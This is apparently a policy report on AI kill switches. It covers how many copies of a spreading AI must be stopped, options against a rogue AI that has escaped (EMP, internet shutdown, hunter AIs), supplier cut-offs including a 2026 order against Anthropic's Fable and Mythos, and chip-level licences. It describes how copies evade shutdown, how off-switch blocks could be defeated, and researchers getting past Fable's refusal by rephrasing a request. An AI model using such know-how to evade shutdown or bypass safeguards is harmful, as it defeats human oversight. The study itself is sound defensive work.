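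### An open-weight model at home

The attacker avoids all these holders by downloading an open-weight model and running it on computers in its own country, where no foreign government has authority over them. The attacker also doesn't need to write the surrounding program. Anthropic notes that public tools such as PentAGI reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

A defender can only block the attacks as they arrive or break into the attacker's computers. A break-in might disrupt an operation for days, but the attacker can reload the weights from a saved copy or, since they are public, download them again.

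Attackers who run open-weight models themselves don't depend on a provider, but they give up capability if the best open-weight models are weaker than the best commercial ones. GTG-1002 used Claude even though the American company that runs it could monitor the group and cut it off, which suggests that in 2025 the group found Claude's ability or convenience worth the risk. A provider's power to close accounts is therefore most useful while its models are clearly better than anything an attacker can run alone. If that gap closes, a state group has little reason to use a service that can be monitored and cut off.

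### A guarded state data centre

A state can also run a secret model of its own in a data centre that its security services protect. The defender may know exactly where the building is, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Reaching the computers inside is harder, because the operators can keep the important ones off the internet.

Stuxnet showed that isolating a network does not fully protect it. Security researchers discovered this malicious software in 2010, after it had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably entered the plant's isolated network on a portable drive. It targeted the controllers of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment, and changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while sending normal readings to the control room. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which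 has officially acknowledged it.

Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The software also infected tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, although it was designed to damage only specific equipment. As a kill switch it was slow and hard to repeat, because the attackers needed detailed knowledge of one plant and Iran could defend against the method once it was public.

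A data centre has comparable weak points in its cooling and power systems. Sabotaging the cooling could force the operators to shut down, and destroying the chips could keep the site out of use until replacements arrived. But model weights, unlike a centrifuge, can be copied, so a state that keeps a copy in another building would lose computing power and time but still have the model. Sabotage is therefore better suited to delaying a large project than to ending an attack already under way. Because it can delay a project, some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

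Bombing the data centre or its power supply would be quicker, but it would also leave copies of the AI elsewhere untouched. It would be an open act of war against a state that may have nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would have to be extremely damaging before a government chose bombing over disconnecting some of its own networks.

### The problem of copies

Copying a model takes little effort, so a defender may have to stop many copies at once. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI system runs as 100 copies, that the defender has a 99% chance of stopping each one, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of stopping them all is

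0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

On average one copy survives. The odds worsen quickly as the number grows.

| Independent copies | Chance of stopping every one, at 99% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100 copies, the defender would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

A single surviving copy of the AI may be enough to undo a shutdown. If that copy and every new one copied themselves once an hour, there would be 128 copies after seven hours. The defender would then have to start again against an operator who knows which shutdown methods worked.

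Real copies are rarely independent, which can help the defender. If all 100 run through one account with one provider, a single action stops either all of them or none, and the chance of stopping them all is 99%. If they run in five data centres, each with its own main switch, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Such shared weaknesses explain why Anthropic could act against a whole campaign, and why an attacker who expects to be stopped would spread copies across companies, countries and types of machine.

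Dependence can also work against the defender. Suppose that stopping the first 50 copies alerts the operator, who moves or hides the other 50, and the defender's chance of stopping each of those falls from 99% to 95%. The chance of stopping all 100 is then 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. Having too few people has a similar effect, because a team that is busy with one copy leaves another alone. In the extreme case, exactly one copy always escapes, and it is equally likely to be any of the 100. The chance of stopping them all is then zero, even though each copy is still stopped 99% of the time.

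A defender with a 99% success rate against single copies can have anywhere from a 0% to a 99% chance of stopping the whole group. That chance depends less on the single-copy rate than on whether the copies share a weak point and whether the defender can strike everywhere before the operator reacts.

The American research organisation RAND posed a problem of this kind in a crisis exercise. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports that many participants thought existing capabilities were insufficient. They said that if a rogue AI agent really was behind the attack in the scenario, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. These judgements are about an invented crisis, but the arithmetic suggests the same conclusion.

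### Vermeer's options against an AI that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), one of the organisers of that exercise, examines what a government could try at that stage. In his scenario, an AI system has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could work globally and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, which leaves three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems sent to fight the first. He excludes cutting the power to particular data centres because it is local, and physical strikes and microwave weapons because he thinks they would be difficult to use on a global scale.

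Unlike the AI in his scenario, a rival state's AI has an owner who will defend it and may retaliate. His analysis still applies to the technical side, because a copy is equally hard to reach whether a government controls it or nobody does.

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires below. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), enough to ruin small components. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment attached to long cables is the most vulnerable.

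Whether this would destroy an AI system is doubtful. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which by the same sum leaves 50 volts in that centimetre of wire, and large computing facilities may be built in a similar way. One explosion also covers less ground than one might expect. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

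15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how much.

The plan would make sense only if four conditions held. The pulses would have to damage enough equipment, and the United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than people's ability to fight back, although it could wreck the power grids that people depend on. Other nuclear states would also have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a nuclear first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The last has almost no chance of holding if the target is a rival's AI, because the strike would be a nuclear attack on that rival. He adds that authorities who know where the targets are would do better to cut power to a group of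 data centres or a region.

### Shutting down the internet

A government could shut down the internet to keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to do this, which the government could combine.

The most drastic method uses the border gateway protocol, the system through which networks share which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need to control nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A government could instead attack the certificates used in a more secure version of the protocol, but too few networks have adopted that version for this to have much effect.

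The domain name system, which turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers went down, stored copies of the directory would keep lookups working for a while, but most lookups would fail after about a day. However, a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly, so this method might inconvenience people more than the AI.

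Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. More than 1,000 exchange points link the world's networks, and undersea cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private cables and satellites would still work. He considers full disconnection infeasible unless engineers first rebuild the internet to allow it.

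All three would do enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces rely on the internet. None would delete any copies of the AI, so people would still have to find and remove them, and organise that work without the internet.

During a global internet shutdown, a rival's model in a guarded data centre would keep running but lose most of its routes to foreign targets. A state under attack could get part of this protection by disconnecting only itself. Vermeer notes that pressure on American backbone companies alone might isolate the United States from the global internet. That would be easier than a global shutdown and would need no foreign cooperation, but the country would bear all the disruption, and any copy of the model already inside it would remain.

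### AI systems sent to fight other AI systems

The last option is to release software that spreads from computer to computer the way the rogue AI does. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the AI and delete them.

The hunter and the vermin would both have to break into other people's computers and withstand a capable opponent. Vermeer assumes that the hacking ability would exist by then, because the rogue AI would already have it. Controlling them is the greater difficulty. A hunter with strict limits may be too weak to win, but without those limits it could become a second rogue AI. Even a kill switch for the vermin has a drawback, because the rogue AI might find it and use it.

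The hunter's one real advantage would be computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into. That advantage disappears if the opponent is a state, which has its own data centres. The hunter would also have to enter that state's computers without permission, which the state would probably treat as an ordinary cyberattack.

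Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. Nobody has shown that one could clear a determined opponent out of a large network. He suggests layering the options, for example by sending in the hunter first and then restricting the internet so that surviving copies can't spread. He concludes that existing tools probably can't effectively stop an AI once it has spread worldwide.

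His conditions account for some of this pessimism. He requires one country to act alone, at once and everywhere, which excludes the methods with the best record, closing accounts and having owners switch off their servers. He similarly argues that governments should plan with partners in advance so that each can act quickly on its own territory. Such a plan could cover companies and servers in friendly countries, but not a model that a rival government runs at home and wants to keep running.

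## Control kept by the state or company that supplies a system

A supplier can usually stop a system without breaking into it, by cutting off the servers, updates or parts that the user relies on. The supplier doesn't have to find or reach the system, the two hardest steps in disabling a rival's system by force. But this works only against people who use the supplier's products.

### How a supplier keeps its hold

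A supplier has the most control over an AI model that it runs on its own servers, because a customer it cuts off has no copy to run. Placing the servers in the customer's country doesn't prevent a cutoff, because, according to Mondaq, the supplier can still connect to them and shut down the service. Contracts offer little protection either. For example, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits without being liable for the customer's losses.

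When the customer owns the machine, the supplier's control is weaker and usually slower.

| What the supplier withholds | When the user feels it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Within minutes | Move to another model |
| Satellite service | Within minutes | Use another link, or rely on the lost-link behaviour |
| Renewal of an expiring credential | When the current one runs out | Try to remove the check |
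| Software updates | Over months, as flaws stay unrepaired | Write its own repairs, if it has the code |
| Mission data | When the enemy changes its equipment | Collect and program its own data |
| Spare parts | Over months or years | Strip parts from other machines, buy elsewhere or make copies |

These times are rough estimates. An expiring credential works like the operating licences proposed for AI chips. If each machine in a fleet must renew every 30 days and the renewal dates are evenly spread, a third of the machines will stop within ten days after the supplier starts refusing renewals. Mission data are files that help a military aircraft recognise things such as enemy radars. An aircraft with old files still flies, but its crew may not recognise a new threat.

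A supplier can withhold software updates, so that the machine slowly becomes outdated. If the supplier can install updates remotely, it could also send one that stops the machine at once.

Withholding spare parts can take a long time to disable a fleet. Suppose a supplier stops sending parts and 3% of the working aircraft then become unusable each month. Half the fleet is still flying after 23 months. In a six-week war the owner would lose between 4% and 5% of its aircraft, though heavy flying would wear them out faster. Withholding parts therefore can't stop an attack that has already begun, but it could make a buyer hesitate before starting a long war.

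### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest example of a supplier's control over AI is the American order against Anthropic introduced in the first section. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos has fewer. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos only to around 50 trusted organisations so that they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

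On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using two of its models. The ban covered even foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

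The letter didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to make Fable identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, explains that when Fable refused to review the researchers' code for security problems, they asked it to fix the code instead.

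The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and about what happened before the letter. According to Rozenshtein's legal analysis, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to CEPA.

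Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit code. The company was judging its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The government based its case on an internal evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Four House members had already asked for the technical evidence and whether the government had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

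The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. All the organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos.

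To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government computing power for research and expanded early access to some new models. The controls thus gave Washington lasting influence over Anthropic as well as a temporary stop.

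### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. It has often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

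Perez had found no stated legal basis for the order, but the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, gives one. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cites a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. This rule is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadians and Germans. The letter also cites a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

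The main legal dispute is whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable never receives its weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the difficulty as capability crossing the border without the technology.

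A Harvard Law Review essay calls it a stretch to treat such access as a release, since the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If that transfers enough of the capability, access starts to resemble an export. The essay responds that the rule on releases to foreigners exempts programs in machine-readable form, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from them.

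Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter appeared, was more favourable to the government. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But he doubted this could justify a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

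The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The legal doubts did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before objecting. A company threatened with prosecution will usually do the same, so a supplier's government can cut off foreign customers before any court has considered whether that is legal. Kessler told Congress that he hadn't needed formal approval from other departments, and that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

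### How allied governments reacted

The US Commerce Department made no exception for allies. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it days later. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays a disputed press report that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

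The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

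The practical damage was probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that the models had only just come out, so few companies could have built a business on them. Some politicians, however, described serious losses. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting one of the models, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The same order would have done far more harm if hospitals had been using the model for two years.

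A US presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system their staff depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a week later the government made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments depended on. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. That might give allies earlier warning, but an American company would still run the servers and the US government could still give it orders.

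### Fighters, harvesters, buses and satellite terminals

A buyer who has the machine itself is harder to cut off, and the public evidence is more mixed. In March 2025, after the United States had paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, fears spread in Europe that the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly, had an instant off-switch. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that any kill switch existed, as did Belgian and Swiss officials. All of them had reasons to reassure the public, and outsiders can't inspect the aircraft's software, but nobody has publicly produced evidence of a switch.

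A gradual loss of capability is a better-founded concern. Most F-35 operators depend on the United States for mission data, software and many spare parts. If the United States withheld them, the aircraft would still fly at first but would become less useful over time. Fear of this can deter buyers even while supplies continue. In 2025, Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when he expressed doubts about buying the F-35.

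A local businessman told CNN that in 2022 Russian troops took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some went to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the combine harvesters wouldn't start because somebody had locked them remotely. The lock worked from hundreds of miles away, on people who had never agreed to it. But CNN's source also said the thieves had found advisers who were trying to bypass it, and an army would have more time and better engineers. Using a lock against thieves probably doesn't deter honest buyers, though it reminds them that the lock exists.

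In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested two electric buses, one Dutch and one Chinese, inside a mine that kept out other radio signals. Yutong, which made the Chinese bus, could update its software remotely and had remote access to the system controlling its battery and power supply. The Dutch bus couldn't receive remote updates. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop its bus or make it unusable, though nobody is known to have stopped a bus this way. Ruter also found that it could disconnect the bus from the internet fairly easily, which would prevent both remote stops and remote updates. It kept its Chinese buses but planned stricter security requirements for future purchases.

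In September 2022 Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, the American company that owns Starlink, refused a request to provide satellite coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. His biographer first wrote that Musk had ordered the service there switched off, then corrected the account because the service had not been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered service cut in autumn 2022 over areas where Ukrainian troops were advancing, which SpaceX disputed.

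In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine began restricting Starlink service in Ukraine to registered terminals. Ukrainian officials said this disconnected terminals that Russian forces had been using without permission. Ukraine still depends on Starlink. Its Hornet drones carry the terminals more than three years after the refusal near Crimea, presumably because no other network offers the same service.

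### Why customers and allies are easier to reach than rivals

A government that expects a supplier to cut it off avoids depending on that supplier. Allies expect the supplier to behave well, so they buy more, connect more of their systems and remove fewer checks. As a result, the supplier can switch off more of a close ally's systems than those of a government that distrusts it.

A supplier can cut off a foreign rival that uses its product without approval. GTG-1002 lost its Claude accounts, Russian units lost the use of their Starlink terminals, and Russian thieves couldn't start the harvesters. Such a rival usually knows that it may lose access, so it has good reason to prepare a substitute.

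The June order shows that a broad cut-off can be poorly suited to its purpose. If Anthropic's tests were right, a hostile hacker could get the same help from a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. The order also took Mythos away from allied defenders. CEPA expects Chinese systems, which often have fewer safeguards, to match Fable within months. The order makes more sense if Fable was more dangerous than Anthropic admits, or if the government mainly wanted to make the company repair its safeguards.

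### Whether buyers will leave

A supplier that uses its kill switch shows customers that it is willing to. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, who expects unilateral control to give the United States leverage in the short term but make its allies less dependent on it later.

Using a kill switch even once could change which model a buyer chooses. Suppose a foreign model is worth 100 a year to the buyer, a sudden cut-off would cost 200, and the buyer puts the chance of a cut-off at 2% a year. After the first real cut-off, the buyer raises that estimate to 15%. A domestic model is worth 80 a year, but switching to it costs 60, or 12 a year over five years. The buyer can also keep the foreign model and pay 5 a year for a backup that reduces the cost of a cut-off to 50.

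| Choice | Yearly value at a 2% risk | Yearly value at a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model alone | 96 | 70 |
| Foreign model with a backup | 94 | 87.5 |
| Domestic model, including the cost of moving | 68 | 68 |

Before the cut-off, the buyer's best choice is to use the foreign model alone. Afterwards it should also pay for the backup, though leaving the supplier is still the worst choice. The supplier keeps its customer, but another cut-off would do only a quarter as much damage. Counting lost customers would therefore understate how much influence a supplier loses when it uses its kill switch.

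Some European institutions had started to leave American suppliers before June. The European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with a French one, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public systems off Microsoft, according to Nolan. On 3 June the European Commission proposed laws meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, part of a package needing an estimated €422 billion over a decade. These steps came before the order, so they weren't reactions to it, but they give buyers who want to leave American suppliers a starting point.

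Europe would find it very hard to leave its foreign suppliers soon. According to figures Nolan cites, the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology, and the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The Commission hasn't confirmed who would pay for its package, and only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen quoted by The Decoder, says that France's Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks the large data centres and power stations it would need.

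Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute concludes that Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats of trade retaliation. An ordinary contract wouldn't have helped in June, because Anthropic could lawfully suspend the service. The threat of retaliation might have helped by giving Washington a reason not to issue the order. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford questions whether Europe needs the best models, and would rather develop smaller ones that run in modest data centres.

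A buyer can also avoid the risk of a cut-off by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer Chinese open-weight models. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that companies may stop publishing their weights. A buyer would keep the models it already had, but these would slowly fall behind newer ones.

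## Off-switches built into AI chips

A buyer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers no longer depends on the model's maker, but it still needs chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so several researchers have proposed building the off-switch into the chip. Whoever controlled the switch could stop any model running on the chip, including one whose weights are public.

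### How an operating licence works

An order telling a chip to stop is unreliable because the owner can block it by unplugging the network cable or shielding the building. An operating licence avoids this problem by requiring the chip to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. If the owner blocks all messages to the chip, it won't receive the next permission and will stop.

To request a licence, the chip identifies itself with a number it has never used before, called a nonce. The owner sends the nonce to the licensing authority. If the authority approves the request, it signs the nonce with a secret key and returns the signed nonce as the licence. The chip checks the signature using a matching public key built into its circuits. The public key can't produce signatures, so someone who takes the chip apart won't find anything that lets them forge a licence. An old licence won't work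 because the chip uses a new nonce for each request.

A valid licence adds to the chip's allowance, which can be a period of time or an amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the second kind, in which the chip performs a set number of operations, then shuts down or slows down until it gets a new licence. An allowance of operations that lasts one month at full speed lasts two at half speed, so an owner who expects to be refused a new licence could save the remaining operations for the most important jobs.

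### Petrie's security blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across a chip, because a single lock would give an attacker a single target. Each block checks licences independently and performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block also has an allowance, which rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

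The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the transistors.

To remove the switch, an attacker has to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The attacker therefore faces the same problem as a defender chasing copies of an AI system, who has to succeed every time. For example, if an attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each of 1,000 blocks and the outcomes are independent, the chance of defeating them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

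If every block had the same design flaw, the outcomes would not be independent, because an attacker who found it could unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different cryptography, and others would use none and rely on a long secret shared with the issuer.

Every block's allowance also resets to zero when the chip powers on, so a power cut would erase whatever was left of a licence. If the issuer had already refused renewal, a brief blackout would complete the shutdown early. This would also inconvenience honest users, who would need new licences after every power failure.

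A faulty block could also stop a chip that an honest owner is entitled to use. Each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of data out of the building, and honest operators of an isolated data centre may refuse to allow this because the data could carry secrets. A rival's guarded military data centre is likely to be isolated too.

### The flexHEG proposal

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting the controls beside the AI chip instead of inside it. Their design, flexHEG, adds a second chip called a guarantee processor and seals both chips in an enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record the chip's work and block work that breaks the rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently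 disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processor could enforce operating licences for everything the chip does, or only for very large training runs. It could also prove that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model. To keep its rules current, it could stop the chip unless the owner installed regular updates, for example every three months. A new rule might then take up to three months to reach every device.

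When a licence expired, the device could fall back to baseline rules that always allowed small jobs or models approved in advance, so a hospital could keep using an approved model during a dispute. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes hardware that slows the AI down instead. Governments might find a partial restriction easier to accept, but a small hacking operation might be able to continue under it.

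The guarantee processor also can't detect a user's intentions, because a model that searches software for weaknesses does the same calculations whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the sealed flexHEG enclosure is easier to protect physically but depends on one processor, while Petrie's blocks back one another up but have no protective shell. The guarantee processor might also slow the AI chip because it handles all of the chip's traffic, and Ansari finds no published work on how much.

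### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and rated how close each was to use. Many components of an off-switch exist, but nobody has combined them into a switch that could withstand a hostile owner.

| Part | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Keys fused into the chip, and checks that its built-in software is genuine | On sale | Present on the H100 |
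| Counters that record the chip's work | On sale | Present on the H100, but designed for debugging, so weak against an owner who wants to cheat |
| Chip features that the maker unlocks after sale | On sale | Intel On Demand, a commercial product rather than a safety measure |
| Tests that hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer | Prototype | Petrie and colleagues cite a demonstration on existing security features |
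| Licences enforced by built-in software on existing chips | Proposed | Petrie's 2024 design |
| Petrie's security blocks | Proposed | Ansari finds no working prototype |
| flexHEG processor and enclosure | Proposed | Open-source security designs could serve as a starting point |
| Joint signing by several governments | Proposed | No prototype; Ansari calls it "speculative" |

The quickest approach would use firmware, the software built into a chip. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that existing chips with common security features could support licences within a year, and that the H100 appeared to have those features. But firmware gives an attacker a single point to break, so Petrie went on to design the blocks.

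New hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If chip companies had begun at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adding the guarantee processor to future AI chips as a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon. That might simplify the design work, but the owners of existing chips would still have to replace them.

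Petrie and colleagues say they are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though early versions may be less secure. Ansari's rating is more cautious. Although it is based on reading other people's work rather than testing hardware, it shows that Petrie and colleagues' confidence isn't yet based on a working device.

### How long a refusal takes

When an issuer refuses to renew licences, each chip runs until its current licence expires. If licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, chips keep running for 15 days on average and 30 days at most.

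With shorter licences, chips stop sooner after the issuer refuses to renew them. Shorter licences also leave less time to repair an outage at the issuer, because a chip stops when its licence runs out, whether the issuer has refused renewal or is offline. The next table assumes that chips renew only when their licences run out and that the issuer is offline for three days.

| Licence length | Average wait after a refusal | Longest wait | Chips stopped by a three-day outage |
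|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 3% |

Renewing licences early could protect chips from outages. If every chip renewed its 30-day licence after 15 days, it would always have at least 15 days left, so a three-day outage would stop none of them. But if renewal were refused, no chip would stop for the first 15 days, and the average wait would rise to 22.5 days.

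Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore communication or carry new licences to the site on a storage device. Waiting for a licence to expire would be fast enough to interrupt a training run that takes months, but far too slow to stop a hacking agent that can break into a government website in a morning. If two states went to war, either might also attack the licence issuer, since a long enough outage would shut down the other side's chips.

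### Who should sign

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, points out that whoever holds the signing key governs the device. The licence is another form of supplier-held control if one government holds the key, but it could become an agreed switch if several do. Petrie and colleagues consider accepting a signature from any one of a set of governments, or requiring signatures from a majority or all of them.

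Suppose three holders decide independently. Each wrongly refuses 5% of the renewals that ought to go through, and rightly refuses 80% of those that ought to be stopped. These rates are an illustration. If a renewal needs two signatures, two refusals stop the chip, and the chance of a wrongful stop is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

Replacing 0.05 with 0.8 and 0.95 with 0.2 gives the chance of a warranted stop, about 90%. The last column below differs only in assuming that one of the three holders is the chip owner's government, which always signs.

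| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop | Wrongful stops | Warranted stops | Warranted stops if the owner's government always signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 0.01% | 51% | 0% |
| Two | Two | 0.7% | 90% | 64% |
| Three | One | 14% | 99% | 96% |

Requiring two signatures out of three is better than relying on a single holder, who would make wrongful stops 5% of the time and warranted ones 80%. But a state that is about to lose its chips will not vote against itself. If one signature is enough, it can license its own chips forever. If two are needed, both of the other holders have to refuse to stop the chips from being licensed. If all three are needed, either of the others can stop the chips alone, which works well against a cheat but gives a rival a veto over all the computing the licences cover.

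These percentages are for a single renewal. Over twelve renewals, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 8% if two signatures are needed and 84% if all three are. Few governments would run anything important on chips that were likely to be wrongly stopped within a year.

If two of the three holders always vote together, as two allies might against a rival, the two-signature rule gives the same results as a single holder, 5% and 80%.

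A key holder may also fail to answer because of a cyberattack or a change of government, and the chip would treat a missing answer as a refusal. Ansari lists this among the unsolved problems of joint signing, along with how to store the keys and who chooses the signatories.

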